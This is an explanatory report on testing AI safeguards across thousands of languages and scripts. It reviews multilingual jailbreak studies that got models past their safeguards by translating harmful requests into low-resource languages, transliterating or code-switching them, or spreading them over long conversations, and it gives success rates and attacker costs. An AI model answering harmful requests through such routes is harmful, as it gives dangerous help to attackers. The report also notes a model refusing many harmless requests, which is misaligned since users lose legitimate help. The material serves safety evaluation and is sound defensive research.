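# Testing AI Safeguards Across Thousands of Languages and Encodings: How to Make a Coverage Claim That Holds

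## Why safeguards cannot be tested in every language

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text and can then answer questions, write and translate. Companies offer these models to the public as chatbots and build them into other software. Some people ask for dangerous things, such as instructions for a weapon or a script for a fraud, and anything developers use to try to stop their systems from helping is a safeguard. Developers and outside evaluators test safeguards by sending a system harmful requests and counting how often it complies. They nearly always test in a handful of languages, while users may write in any of several thousand.

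### The parts of a safeguard and how people test them

One part of a safeguard is trained into the model itself. After the model has learned from general text, developers train it further on people's judgments of good and bad answers, until it declines most harmful requests. The other parts are filters, which are separate programs that label text as safe or unsafe and are now often language models themselves. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter for 13 language settings and compares it with 11 existing multilingual filters. An outsider who gets a refusal often cannot tell which part of the safeguard produced it.

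Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes how companies usually do this before a release. Testers try to jailbreak the system, meaning get past its safeguards, and the company then fixes the weaknesses they find with more safety training or more filters.

The usual measure is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. Many papers call it the attack success rate or jailbreak rate. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, labels every answer. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, used three labels: safe, unsafe, and invalid for answers that were incoherent or beside the point. Their rate is then

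unsafe-response rate = unsafe answers ÷ (safe + unsafe + invalid answers)

The unsafe-answer rate includes invalid answers in its denominator, so a model that barely understands a language can score well. Deng and colleagues sent Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, 315 harmful requests in each of several languages. In Bengali, 1.3% of the answers were unsafe and 40.6% were invalid. In English, 0.6% were unsafe and none were invalid. The low unsafe rate in Bengali is partly due to the model's poor grasp of the language, so it doesn't show that the safeguard works about as well there as in English.

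### Seven thousand languages

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that people speak more than 7,000 languages and that text data is easy to get for only about 1,500 of them. Safety benchmarks, the fixed sets of test requests that researchers use to compare models, cover far fewer. According to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), MultiJail (Deng and colleagues) and XSafety cover 10 languages each, or roughly one in every 700 spoken. BabelSafe covers 13 and *Minionese* covers 18.

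*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) mentions one safety filter with reported coverage of 17 languages and another with reported coverage of 119. Even 119 is under 2% of the world's languages. The paper adds that multilingual data for such filters relies substantially on machine translation of English safety data.

Even a rich laboratory would struggle to test the remaining languages. For MultiJail, native speakers translated 315 English requests into nine languages, and a separate group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations. Doing the same for 7,000 languages would produce about 2.2 million translated requests (315 × 7,000), and the laboratory would have to run them all again for every new version of a model. Speakers may also become unavailable. Peppin and colleagues report that the Burmese group in Aya, a project that recruited volunteers around the world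 to write training data, began with 35 motivated people and stopped when civil war broke out. Language models can replace some human judges, but they too are likely to be less reliable in languages with little data.

Even a full list of languages would not cover every form an input can take. People write one language in several scripts and dialects, mix languages within a sentence, and can disguise text with an unlimited number of ciphers.

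Even among the languages they can test, safety researchers have studied English far more than any other. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety" in the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology. They discarded 28% as off topic and recorded which languages the rest studied. English-only papers outnumbered all others in every year, by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth of the attention that English received. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, which also covered some 30 other languages.

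About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they studied, while every paper that covered other languages did. Readers of those that didn't could easily mistake a finding about English for one about language models in general.

The survey left out the large machine-learning conferences and unpublished work. It probably still overstates the field's linguistic diversity, because it covered the ACL venues, which were expected to have the most linguistically diverse work. It also found that, of 24 top-ranked models with a published system report, 20 had wide multilingual support, but developers reported safety training and red-teaming in several languages for only 5. More than a year later, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) still calls open multilingual safety data scarce.

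### Why protection can differ between languages

A model learns languages and refusals at different stages, from different data. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns from text gathered mostly from the web, which contains many languages. Peppin and colleagues point out that even supposedly monolingual collections include other languages, so a model can become usable in a language that its maker never claimed to support. The later stages use much smaller sets of examples, and the data that teaches models to follow instructions is almost entirely English. If a model learns to refuse harmful requests only in the languages of those examples, it can understand a harmful request in Zulu and answer it. Researchers call this mismatched generalization, meaning that the model's abilities extend to more languages than its safety training does.

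Deng and colleagues have some evidence that training data is the cause. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 question-and-answer pairs, 50 in each of MultiJail's 10 languages, about 30% of them harmful requests. The average unsafe-response rate in the nine languages other than English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. They also tested SeaLLM, a model trained specially for Southeast Asian languages. It gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of requests in Thai and 2.9% in Vietnamese, but 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili. SeaLLM had both extra pretraining and extra fine-tuning in its region's languages, so that comparison cannot separate their effects. The ChatGPT experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of fine-tuning.

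The amount of text available in a language should therefore give a rough idea of the risk, and researchers classify languages as high-, medium- or low-resource. Deng and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A share above 1% is high, 0.1% to 1% is medium, and below 0.1% is low. The level has little to do with the number of speakers. Bengali counts as low-resource even though it has about 285 million native speakers. Other researchers classify languages differently, and Bengali is a medium-resource language in the GPT-4 study by Yong and colleagues.

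A harmful answer requires both a model competent enough to give one and a safeguard that fails to stop it, so risk does not always rise as a language's data becomes scarcer. In the languages with the least data, the model may lack that competence. When Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in Hmong and Guarani, about 66% of its answers in each language were unclear, and in many of these it merely identified the language or translated the request into English. This accidental protection weakens as models improve. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, compared 82 model configurations and found that average scores for translating low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive releases, with the best recent models at about 0.74. If a language was safe in an old test only because the model could not speak it, it needs to be tested again on newer models.

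### What the 2023 studies found

Yong and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, an English benchmark, and used software to translate them into 12 languages. They sent the requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and labelled the answers by hand. The unsafe-response rate was just under 1% in English, but 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. It was at or below 15% in every high- or medium-resource language tested.

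Later papers tend to quote this study's 79% failure rate, which counts a safeguard as having failed if a request worked in at least one of the four low-resource languages. That is a sensible measure of what a persistent attacker could get. However, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* compares it with the 1% rate for English, which sets four attempts against one. The worst single language had a failure rate of 53%, which can be compared directly with the English figure.

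Deng and colleagues found the same pattern at lower levels at about the same time. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of plain translated requests in high-resource languages other than English and 10.2% in low-resource ones. ChatGPT, an older and weaker model, did so for 4.3% and 14.9%. Both models stayed below 1% in English. Over the whole set, GPT-4 answered 27% of requests unsafely in at least one language, although its average in a single language other than English was only 6%.

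One group reported 53% and the other about 10% largely because they tested different languages. Both used the same version of GPT-4, and their results were fairly close in the five languages they shared, despite different requests and translators. The two rates were 13.3% and 12.7% in Bengali, 3.7% and 3.5% in Arabic, and 2.7% and 3.5% in Chinese. Italian and Thai differed more, but by no more than about five percentage points. The high rates came from Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which only Yong and colleagues tested. If they had picked four other low-resource languages, their headline figure might have been quite different.

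### Where things stand in 2026

In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English and four African languages (Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu). One experiment sent single translated requests from MultiJail. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Only 47 requests passed a strict check of translation quality, so the Zulu figure represents about eight harmful answers.

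Marx and Dunaiski compare their results with the wrong 2023 figure when they conclude that translation alone no longer works well. The 83% rate they cite for Swahili comes from a part of Deng and colleagues' study that added a known jailbreak instruction to every request. With that instruction, ChatGPT also gave unsafe answers to 72% of requests in English. Marx and Dunaiski sent plain Swahili requests, and the 2023 success rate for those was 7.9%.

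Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the conclusion in *ROK-FORTRESS*, where they reran MultiJail on 13 mostly newer models. The average unsafe-response rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that chance could explain. The gap was practically zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small open model Llama 3.1-8B. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also found Llama 3.1-8B weaker outside English. Closing the gap does not make a model safe, since the average unsafe-response rate was 22% even in high-resource languages. For some leading models, English is the less safe language.

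*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports similar results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both in English and across all four languages tested, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four. Because English makes up a quarter of the full set, Gemini's average score in the other three languages must be about 0.16 lower than in English.

In their second experiment, Marx and Dunaiski used 55 longer conversations that spread the harmful purpose over several messages. Across the seven models, these drew harmful answers in 53% to 84% of cases in English, 60% to 78% in Afrikaans, 42% to 71% in Swahili, and 22% to 58% in Xhosa and Zulu. Later work, including *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026), has quoted the Swahili range as if it held for low-resource languages in general, but the ranges for the other three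 differ. The weakness lies mainly in long conversations, where the low-resource languages did no worse than English. All 55 conversations came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already succeeded, which pushes the rates up.

Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates in Xhosa and Zulu to bad machine translation, and the many garbled answers in those languages support this explanation. They then asked native speakers to improve the opening message and carry on the conversation themselves. The rate rose by about 12 points in Xhosa and 13 in Zulu, which they took as confirmation, but it also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. A person who adapts to the model's answers is a stronger tester than a fixed script in any language, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better Xhosa or Zulu.

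For single requests, the best-protected models of 2026 show little or no gap in the languages these studies tested. But MultiJail has been public since 2023, its 10 languages all have tens of millions of speakers, and any developer who wants to close a gap in those languages can find the data and translators to do it. MultiJail did not include Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and thousands of languages are still not in any test set. These results therefore don't show how well safeguards work in untested languages.

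## Stating exactly what is claimed

A developer who announces that a chatbot is "safe in 50 languages" may mean that testers saw few harmful answers across all 50 combined, few in each language, or none in any of them. A system can meet one of these claims and badly fail another. For example, if it gives unsafe responses to none of the harmful requests in 49 languages but to half of them in the last, its average unsafe-response rate across the 50 languages is only 1%.

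The headline figures in *How I Aligned Your Model* are averages across 60 languages, for open models given 200 harmful requests. Olmo 3.1 gave no harmful answers to the original English requests, but it gave them to translated versions 13.7% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 gave harmful answers 13.0% of the time in English and 5.3% on average in translation. The English scores did not predict these averages, and an average alone doesn't show in which languages a model's safeguards are weak.

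### What a claim has to name

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first write down what their safeguards must achieve, against which threat actors, and under what assumptions. For a claim about many languages, that means naming the system, the inputs, the harms, the kind of user, the failure threshold and the confidence.

The system may be a model on its own or a product with filters around it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, sent plain harmful requests to four commercial models and found that the providers' interfaces blocked some before the model could answer, including most of the biology requests. A company that runs the same model without those filters can't rely on the result. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that, across ten models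 and seven languages, models were on average more likely to call a tool for a harmful request when it was not in English. Yet translating the web pages they retrieved did not consistently make their answers more harmful. Evidence about a system's answers is therefore not enough to establish how safely it uses tools.

A description of the inputs has to include other details along with the languages, such as whether the tests covered long conversations. The models that Marx and Dunaiski tested gave harmful answers far more often in long conversations than in response to single requests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* argues that anyone who releases a benchmark should also list the languages, jurisdictions and settings it does not represent.

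The same paper shows why a claim should specify which harmful requests were tested. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 1 of 50 self-contained harmful requests (2%), but to 6 of 25 that came with supporting context (24%). The second figure is uncertain because a small model labelled those six answers and no Yoruba speaker checked them. Still, a single rate for "harmful requests in Yoruba" would depend heavily on the mix of these two request types. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) explicitly states its scope as two models, ten languages and five harm categories, including privacy and violent crime.

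"Failure threshold" covers both what counts as a harmful answer and how many such answers are tolerable. Yong and colleagues counted any answer that engaged with the request on topic, while Timm and colleagues counted only answers that gave specific, usable detail towards the attacker's goal. The same answers could easily produce a higher failure rate under the looser rule.

Setting a limit on refusals of harmless requests also helps, since a system that refuses everything has an unsafe-response rate of zero. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of translated requests but refused 31.8% of harmless ones built from the same templates. The true refusal rate for harmless requests may be lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe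 and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to track both rates in every language.

How much confidence a test result justifies depends on what the tested items are meant to represent. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, separates a model's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of performance on the wider set are more uncertain, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. A claim about untested languages generalizes twice, from the test requests to other requests and from the tested languages to other languages.

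With all of this filled in, an illustrative claim might read:

> With its filters on, the November release gives harmful answers to at most 2% of single-message requests for help with fraud or weapons in at least 95% of the 300 languages on the attached list. This claim covers requests made once, in the language's usual script. We hold it with 95% confidence.

It is clumsy, but another evaluator could test it and show it to be false.

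### Claims in order of strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Testers found few harmful answers in the languages they tried | The results, with the requests, the judge and the system version |
| Across all users, harmful requests rarely succeed | Rates in the languages people use most, and data on how much they use each |
| Most languages on a list (say 95%) are below a threshold | A random sample of languages from the list, with enough requests in each |
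| Every language on the list is below the threshold | A test in every language, or a sound argument that protection carries over to the rest |
| No determined attacker could find a language that works | A search by skilled attackers that finds nothing, and a reason to think a better search would also fail |

The order is only rough in the middle, because a low average over users and a high share of safe languages do not imply each other. Suppose 10 languages account for 95% of a product's harmful requests and have an unsafe-response rate of 0.1%, while 190 others share the remaining 5% and have a rate of 10%. The average over users is about 0.6%, but the rate in 95% of the languages is a hundred times higher than in the other 10. If English were the only weak language, nearly every language would pass, but the average over users would be high.

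Claiming that a safeguard works in every language requires stronger evidence than claiming it works in most. If exactly one of 200 languages is weak, a random sample of 50 will miss it three times out of four. Sampling can put an upper bound on the number of weak languages, but showing that there are none requires testing every language or an argument about how the safeguard works.

One language that gets past the safeguards is enough to refute the strongest claim, and past test results are discouraging. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) summarises the UK AI Security Institute's testing up to late 2025. The institute's testers had broken every system they tried, in times ranging from minutes to hours.

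### Ordinary users and attackers

Deng and colleagues distinguish people who get past a safeguard by accident, simply by writing in their own language, from people who do it on purpose. Ordinary users arrive roughly in proportion to the number of speakers who use the product. For them as a group, the natural measure weights each language by its share of use:

average over users = sum over languages of (share of harmful requests in that language × unsafe-response rate in that language)

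This average can be low even when the rate in one community's language is high. Lucas and colleagues point out that Javanese has 83 million speakers. Someone who writes only in Javanese faces the Javanese rate, whatever the average is, so protecting such users requires a threshold for each language.

An attacker who speaks only English can use translation software to send requests in dozens of other languages and keep whichever works. Two further measures cover such attackers. The worst-language rate is the highest unsafe-response rate in any single language, and it applies to an attacker who picks one language and stays with it. The any-language failure rate is the share of requests that succeed in at least one language, and it applies to an attacker who tries every language for each request. The any-language failure rate is always at least as high as the worst-language rate, which is always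 at least as high as the average.

The any-language, worst-language and average attack success rates can differ widely. When Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in four low-resource languages, the any-language rate was 79%, the worst-language rate was 53%, and the unweighted average was 35%.

A claim about plain requests does not cover requests that include a jailbreak instruction. When Deng and colleagues added a known jailbreak instruction to their requests, GPT-4's average failure rate across nine languages rose from 6% to 41%. The share of requests for which it failed in at least one language rose from 27% to 79%.

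The any-language rate depends heavily on the number of languages. Suppose a system has an unsafe-response rate of 0.5% in each of 200 languages, and that unsafe responses occur independently across languages. The probability that a request gets a safe response in all 200 is 0.995^200, or about 37%. Every language would pass a 1% threshold, but an attacker who tried the request in all 200 would get at least one unsafe response about 63% of the time.

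Safeguard failures tend to be correlated across languages. Some requests are easy to refuse in any language, while others are borderline or oddly worded and get through in several. The failures are therefore concentrated on the same few requests, so fewer requests get through in at least one language than if failures were independent.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a formula that allows for this. They built it for repeated attempts at the same request, but it also works for languages if one treats them as interchangeable attempts. Each request has its own chance of success, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then

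1 − [b/(a+b)] × [(b+1)/(a+b+1)] × … × [(b+N−1)/(a+b+N−1)]

where a/(a+b) is the average rate and 1/(a+b+1) is the correlation between two attempts at the same request. In the 200-language illustration, a correlation of 0.01 lowers the any-language rate from 63% to about 42%, and a correlation of 0.05 lowers it to about 21%. With perfect correlation it would be 0.5%, the same as in one language. Even 0.05 is a stronger link than it sounds. A request that has succeeded in one language then has a 5.5% chance in another, about 11 times the usual rate.

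The 2023 studies give a rough idea of how strongly failures are correlated across languages. Yong and colleagues observed an any-language rate of 79% in their four low-resource languages, not far below the 84% that independent failures would have produced. Deng and colleagues observed a rate of 27% for GPT-4 in their nine languages, where independent failures would have produced at least 42%. A correlation a little under 0.2 would account for that gap if the languages were equally weak. In the 200-language illustration, the same correlation would lower the any-language rate to about 8%.

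So the answer could be anywhere from 8% to 63%, depending on a number that evaluators rarely report. For the languages they test, they can measure it by sending the same requests in every language and counting how many succeed in at least one.

### Claiming a cost instead of a rate

Since a patient attacker may eventually get through, some evaluators estimate how much work that takes. The AI Security Institute measures expert effort and found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. Davies reports an improvement from about 10 minutes to 7 hours over a similar period.

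Timm and colleagues, at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured the effort in dollars. In July 2026 they tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 expert-guided ones. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278. Expert guidance raised the counts to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

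The leaderboard's cost of more than $14,200 for those two models is a statistical lower bound. If a universal jailbreak exists, the testers are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find it. The bound depends partly on how many combinations the testers tried, and Grok 4.5 has the same figure in biology, where they also found nothing. Someone with a better method might pay far less. The test excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the figures are not "a price anyone would pay on a market". The ranking is more robust than the dollar amounts. Changing the assumed search procedure moved Grok's typical cost between $120 and $925 but did not change the models' order.

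A cost claim suits the language problem because an attacker has to pay to test each language. For example, if 1% of a very long list of languages were weak and each test cost $5, an attacker choosing at random would spend about $500 on average to find a weak one. An attacker who started with languages that researchers had already reported as weak might spend only $5. Whoever makes the claim therefore has to describe how the attacker searches as well as what the search costs. They also need some idea of how much misuse that cost would prevent. The AI Security Institute proposes feeding red-teaming results into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the barriers created by safeguards would deter misuse.

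### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing rates from different papers often doesn't show which system is safer or which attack is stronger. For a comparison to support such a conclusion, they require that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and that each rate be a valid measurement of its quantity.

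Their main example of the first problem is a result by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established one. They generated 392 answers per request for the new attack and judged the most promising, but generated only one for the established attack. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

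They then tried simple repetition themselves, sending 160 unmodified requests 50 times each to the smallest Llama 2 chat model with its randomness turned up. Their judge labelled at least one answer a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Evaluators also can't assume that a ranking of attacks based on single attempts will hold over many attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

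Rates that count attempts in the same way can still mislead if the requests or the judge are faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test set and found only one whose answer would clearly break the provider's policy. Judges cause subtler trouble, because

expected measured rate = true rate × share of harmful answers the judge catches + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers it wrongly flags

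In one worked example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system.

The FAR.AI test provides real error rates for this formula. Its automated judge missed about 33% of the harmful answers in biology but only 11% in cyber, and flagged no safe answers as harmful in either sample. A true rate of 50% in both domains would therefore show up as about 33% in biology and 44% in cyber. Timm and colleagues think their comparison between models holds despite these errors, which is plausible when the counts are 385 and zero. But such errors could account for a gap of a few points between two languages, since a judge is likely to make different mistakes in Zulu than in English.

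## Listing the possible inputs and choosing which languages to test

Evaluators need to list the possible inputs first, then find out which ones the model can handle, and only then choose which to test. A claim to cover 95% of languages means little without a list of the languages counted. If evaluators start from the languages they can already test, readers can't see which ones they left out.

### What the catalogues count

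Most lists of languages start from one of two catalogues, Ethnologue or Glottolog. The 2026 edition of Ethnologue, a subscription reference work, has entries for 7,170 living languages. Glottolog, which linguists edit, had 7,674 spoken first languages on 2 March 2026, according to its *About Languoids* (2026). These fall into 246 families and 183 isolates, which are languages with no known relatives.

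The totals differ by about 500, at least partly because the catalogues count different things. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026) explains that Ethnologue includes languages that people use only as a second language, and some that nobody speaks as a first language but that a community still identifies with. Glottolog's figure covers only languages that a community has used as its first language, including languages that nobody speaks today. It excludes another 564 Glottolog entries, including 227 sign languages, 87 pidgins and 31 artificial languages. An evaluator who copied only the languages in Glottolog's figure would leave out Esperanto, which chatbots can write, and include some extinct languages that linguists know from little more than a word list.

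Where we draw the line between a language and a dialect changes the total far more. Glottolog lists a form of speech as a separate language only if it is not mutually intelligible with any other known language, and otherwise treats it as a dialect. But linguists disagree on hard cases such as Arabic, which some count as one language and others as several because speakers of distant varieties cannot understand each other. Colloquial Hindi and Urdu are so close that some count them as one. The Linguasphere register, which also lists finer varieties, has more than 32,800 coded entries.

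The divisions between languages in a catalogue were not designed for testing safeguards. Hindi and Urdu speakers can chat easily, but they usually write in different scripts, and a filter that catches a request in one script may miss it in the other. An evaluator can therefore reasonably split an entry that linguists keep whole. Readers can follow such changes if the evaluator names the catalogue and its date, keeps its codes, and records every entry added, split or removed.

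Some languages have to be removed from the list because nobody could test them. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* estimates that roughly 40% of languages are endangered, often with fewer than 1,000 users. Peppin and colleagues' figure of about 1,500 languages with readily available text is a more realistic ceiling for a test programme than 7,000. The evaluator should still publish the removed entries, because the coverage claim does not apply to them.

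### Scripts, dialects and mixed languages

Unicode, the standard that lets computers represent text, encodes scripts rather than languages. Unicode's *Supported Scripts* lists 172 scripts as of version 17.0, released in 2025, and a draft of version 18.0, planned for September 2026, adds four more (Unicode, 2026). Many, such as Egyptian hieroglyphs and Linear A, are of interest mainly to historians. The Latin script can be used to write hundreds of languages, Hangul is used almost only for Korean, and Japanese mixes three scripts and often adds Latin letters.

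Multiplying 7,674 languages by 172 scripts gives about 1.3 million combinations, but people write in very few of them. A more useful unit is the language-script pair, which is a language in a script that people use to write it. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built a test set of 174 such pairs in 18 scripts. They class 27 as high-resource, 46 as medium and 101 as low.

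Experiments by Skow and colleagues also show why Hindi in Latin letters needs its own row. They taught a model facts about an invented author, then used questions in romanized Hindi to train it to forget them, a process called unlearning. In one example, the probability score for the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters. When the same question was in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, the score fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Training on Devanagari questions also left the facts accessible through romanized ones. This is indirect evidence about safeguards, because forgetting a fact is different from refusing a request. But developers train both into a model with a limited set of examples, and in this case the effect was mostly confined to the script used in training.

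The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which treats plain translation, dialect, transliteration and code-switching as separate sources of weakness. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Code-switching makes a full list of inputs impossible in practice, because a hundred languages can form 4,950 pairs and a writer can mix each pair in any proportion.

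It is therefore easier to give each language one row in the list, with columns for its usual script, its other scripts, its main dialects and the languages its speakers commonly mix it with. Testers can then test every chosen language in its usual form and cover the other forms in a smaller number of languages. If their claim rests only on the usual forms, they have to state that. Ciphers and other encodings do not fit in the table because anyone can invent a new one.

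### Where a model is capable enough to be misused

The next step is to remove languages in which the model is incapable of giving useful help. Skow and colleagues have unusually broad data on which languages these are. They took small open models from three families (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3) and trained each on new facts in one of 27 languages at a time. They then asked about those facts in the other 173 language-script pairs. They counted a pair as reached by the training if the correct answer's probability score was at least 0.10 and had risen by at least 0.05 because of the training.

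With both question and answer in the new language, the facts became accessible in about 65% of pairs (roughly 113) for Aya and Qwen, but only 30% (roughly 51) for Llama, using the same list and threshold. An evaluator who chose Qwen's test languages from Llama's results would leave out dozens of languages in which Qwen can be useful.

The models also understood more languages than they could answer in. Llama's score for the correct answer rose by 0.45 on average when only the question was in another language, but by 0.03 when the answer had to be in that language too. Aya's rose by 0.49 and 0.14. A model can therefore be open to misuse in a language it writes badly, because it may understand the request and reply in a language it knows better. A screen that tests only how well a model writes a language, such as Hmong, would exclude too many languages.

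Evaluators can do this screening with harmless questions, so that they don't have to tell refusals from failures to understand. They might ask 50 practical questions with answers that are easy to check, requesting a reply once in the same language and once in English, and keep every language in which the model scores above a low threshold on either version. Some questions should be technical, at the level of school chemistry or basic programming, because a model that can discuss the weather in a language may not know its technical vocabulary. The threshold should be low because wrongly dropping a language leaves it untested, which is worse than wasting some tests on a language the model doesn't understand. If evaluators cannot get even harmless questions translated, they should record the model's ability as unknown, not as zero.

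More languages cross the threshold as models get better at low-resource languages, so testers have to rerun the screen for each new model. With an open model, languages can also cross the threshold after release, because anyone can train the model further in a new language. Languages just below the threshold deserve the closest monitoring because they are the most likely to cross it at the next release, possibly before anyone has tested a safeguard in them.

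### Choosing by speakers, resources or threat

Even after screening, the list will usually be too long to test in full within the budget. Linguists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they also want to draw conclusions about all languages from a few. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) borrows three of their terms: the universe is everything the conclusion is about, the frame is the list one can draw from, and the sample is what one draws. The paper also distinguishes a catalogue frame, the languages known to exist, from a corpus frame, the languages with usable material. For safeguards, the corpus frame would be the languages in which testers can both write requests and judge answers. Statistics from a sample support conclusions only about the frame, and extending those conclusions to the universe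 requires a separate argument.

The simplest way to choose languages is by number of speakers. Ethnologue estimates that 23 languages account for more than half the world's population. A developer with usage records can do better by picking the languages people use with the product. Either set suits a claim about the average user, but testing it provides almost no evidence about languages with fewer speakers or users.

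Another option is to test some languages from each resource level, but these may not represent the others at that level. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 12 languages, sorted into resource levels by their share of Common Crawl. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability score, for which higher is worse, ran from 5.9 in Thai to 28.3 in Hungarian, though both are medium-resource languages. Among the high-resource languages, it was 6.1 in Vietnamese and 23.5 in Chinese. Some of this variation may come from the requests, which differ between languages because LinguaSafe includes material native to each. Even so, results in one medium-resource language seem to be a poor guide to results in the others.

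Testers who choose languages by threat start with those used by groups that might attempt serious harm. This makes sense for a claim about particular adversaries, and the Frontier Model Forum includes "regional threat activity" among its criteria. But attackers can use translation software to write in languages they don't speak, so the languages that matter aren't limited to those of known threat groups.

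The Forum's brief, dated 7 July 2026, combines these criteria in a proposal for three tiers:

- Full evaluation for a set of high-priority languages, which developers would choose by number of speakers, presence of risk actors, diversity of families and scripts, and available resources.
- Basic evaluation for additional languages.
- A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, with some targeted research.

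The brief makes an exception for jailbreaks and other adversarial testing, where the threshold for including a language "should be broader", because an attacker can exploit any language, however few people ordinarily use it. That seems right, and it matters more than the tiers. One criterion for the top tier is that resources are available, so the deepest testing tends to go to the languages developers already find easiest to protect, while an attacker would sensibly start with the hardest. The brief does not put numbers on the tiers or define the safety floor, so two companies could both adopt it and test very different sets of languages.

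### Why related languages count for less

Suppose a safeguard passes tests in Danish, Swedish and Norwegian. These results are not independent evidence that it works across languages. The three languages descend from a common ancestor and share much of their vocabulary, so what a model learns in one probably helps it in the others. Passing in all three is weak evidence that the safeguard would pass in an unrelated language such as Zulu.

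Social scientists call this Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across several hundred societies. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might share customs because they had inherited them from the same ancestors or copied them from one another. Tylor would then have counted a single event many times. Languages also borrow from their neighbours, so picking one language from each family does not fully remove the problem. For language models, languages have further links, such as a shared script or training data translated from the same English source.

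How much the relatedness of languages matters depends on the claim. If evaluators draw languages at random from a fixed list to estimate what share of that list is weak, relatedness isn't a problem, because the draw will include related languages in about the same proportion as the list does. It becomes a problem when evaluators pick the languages themselves and treat each as a separate confirmation, or when they pick whole families at random and then test several members of each. Failures can concentrate in particular families, in which case testing 10 languages from two families may provide little more evidence than testing one from each.

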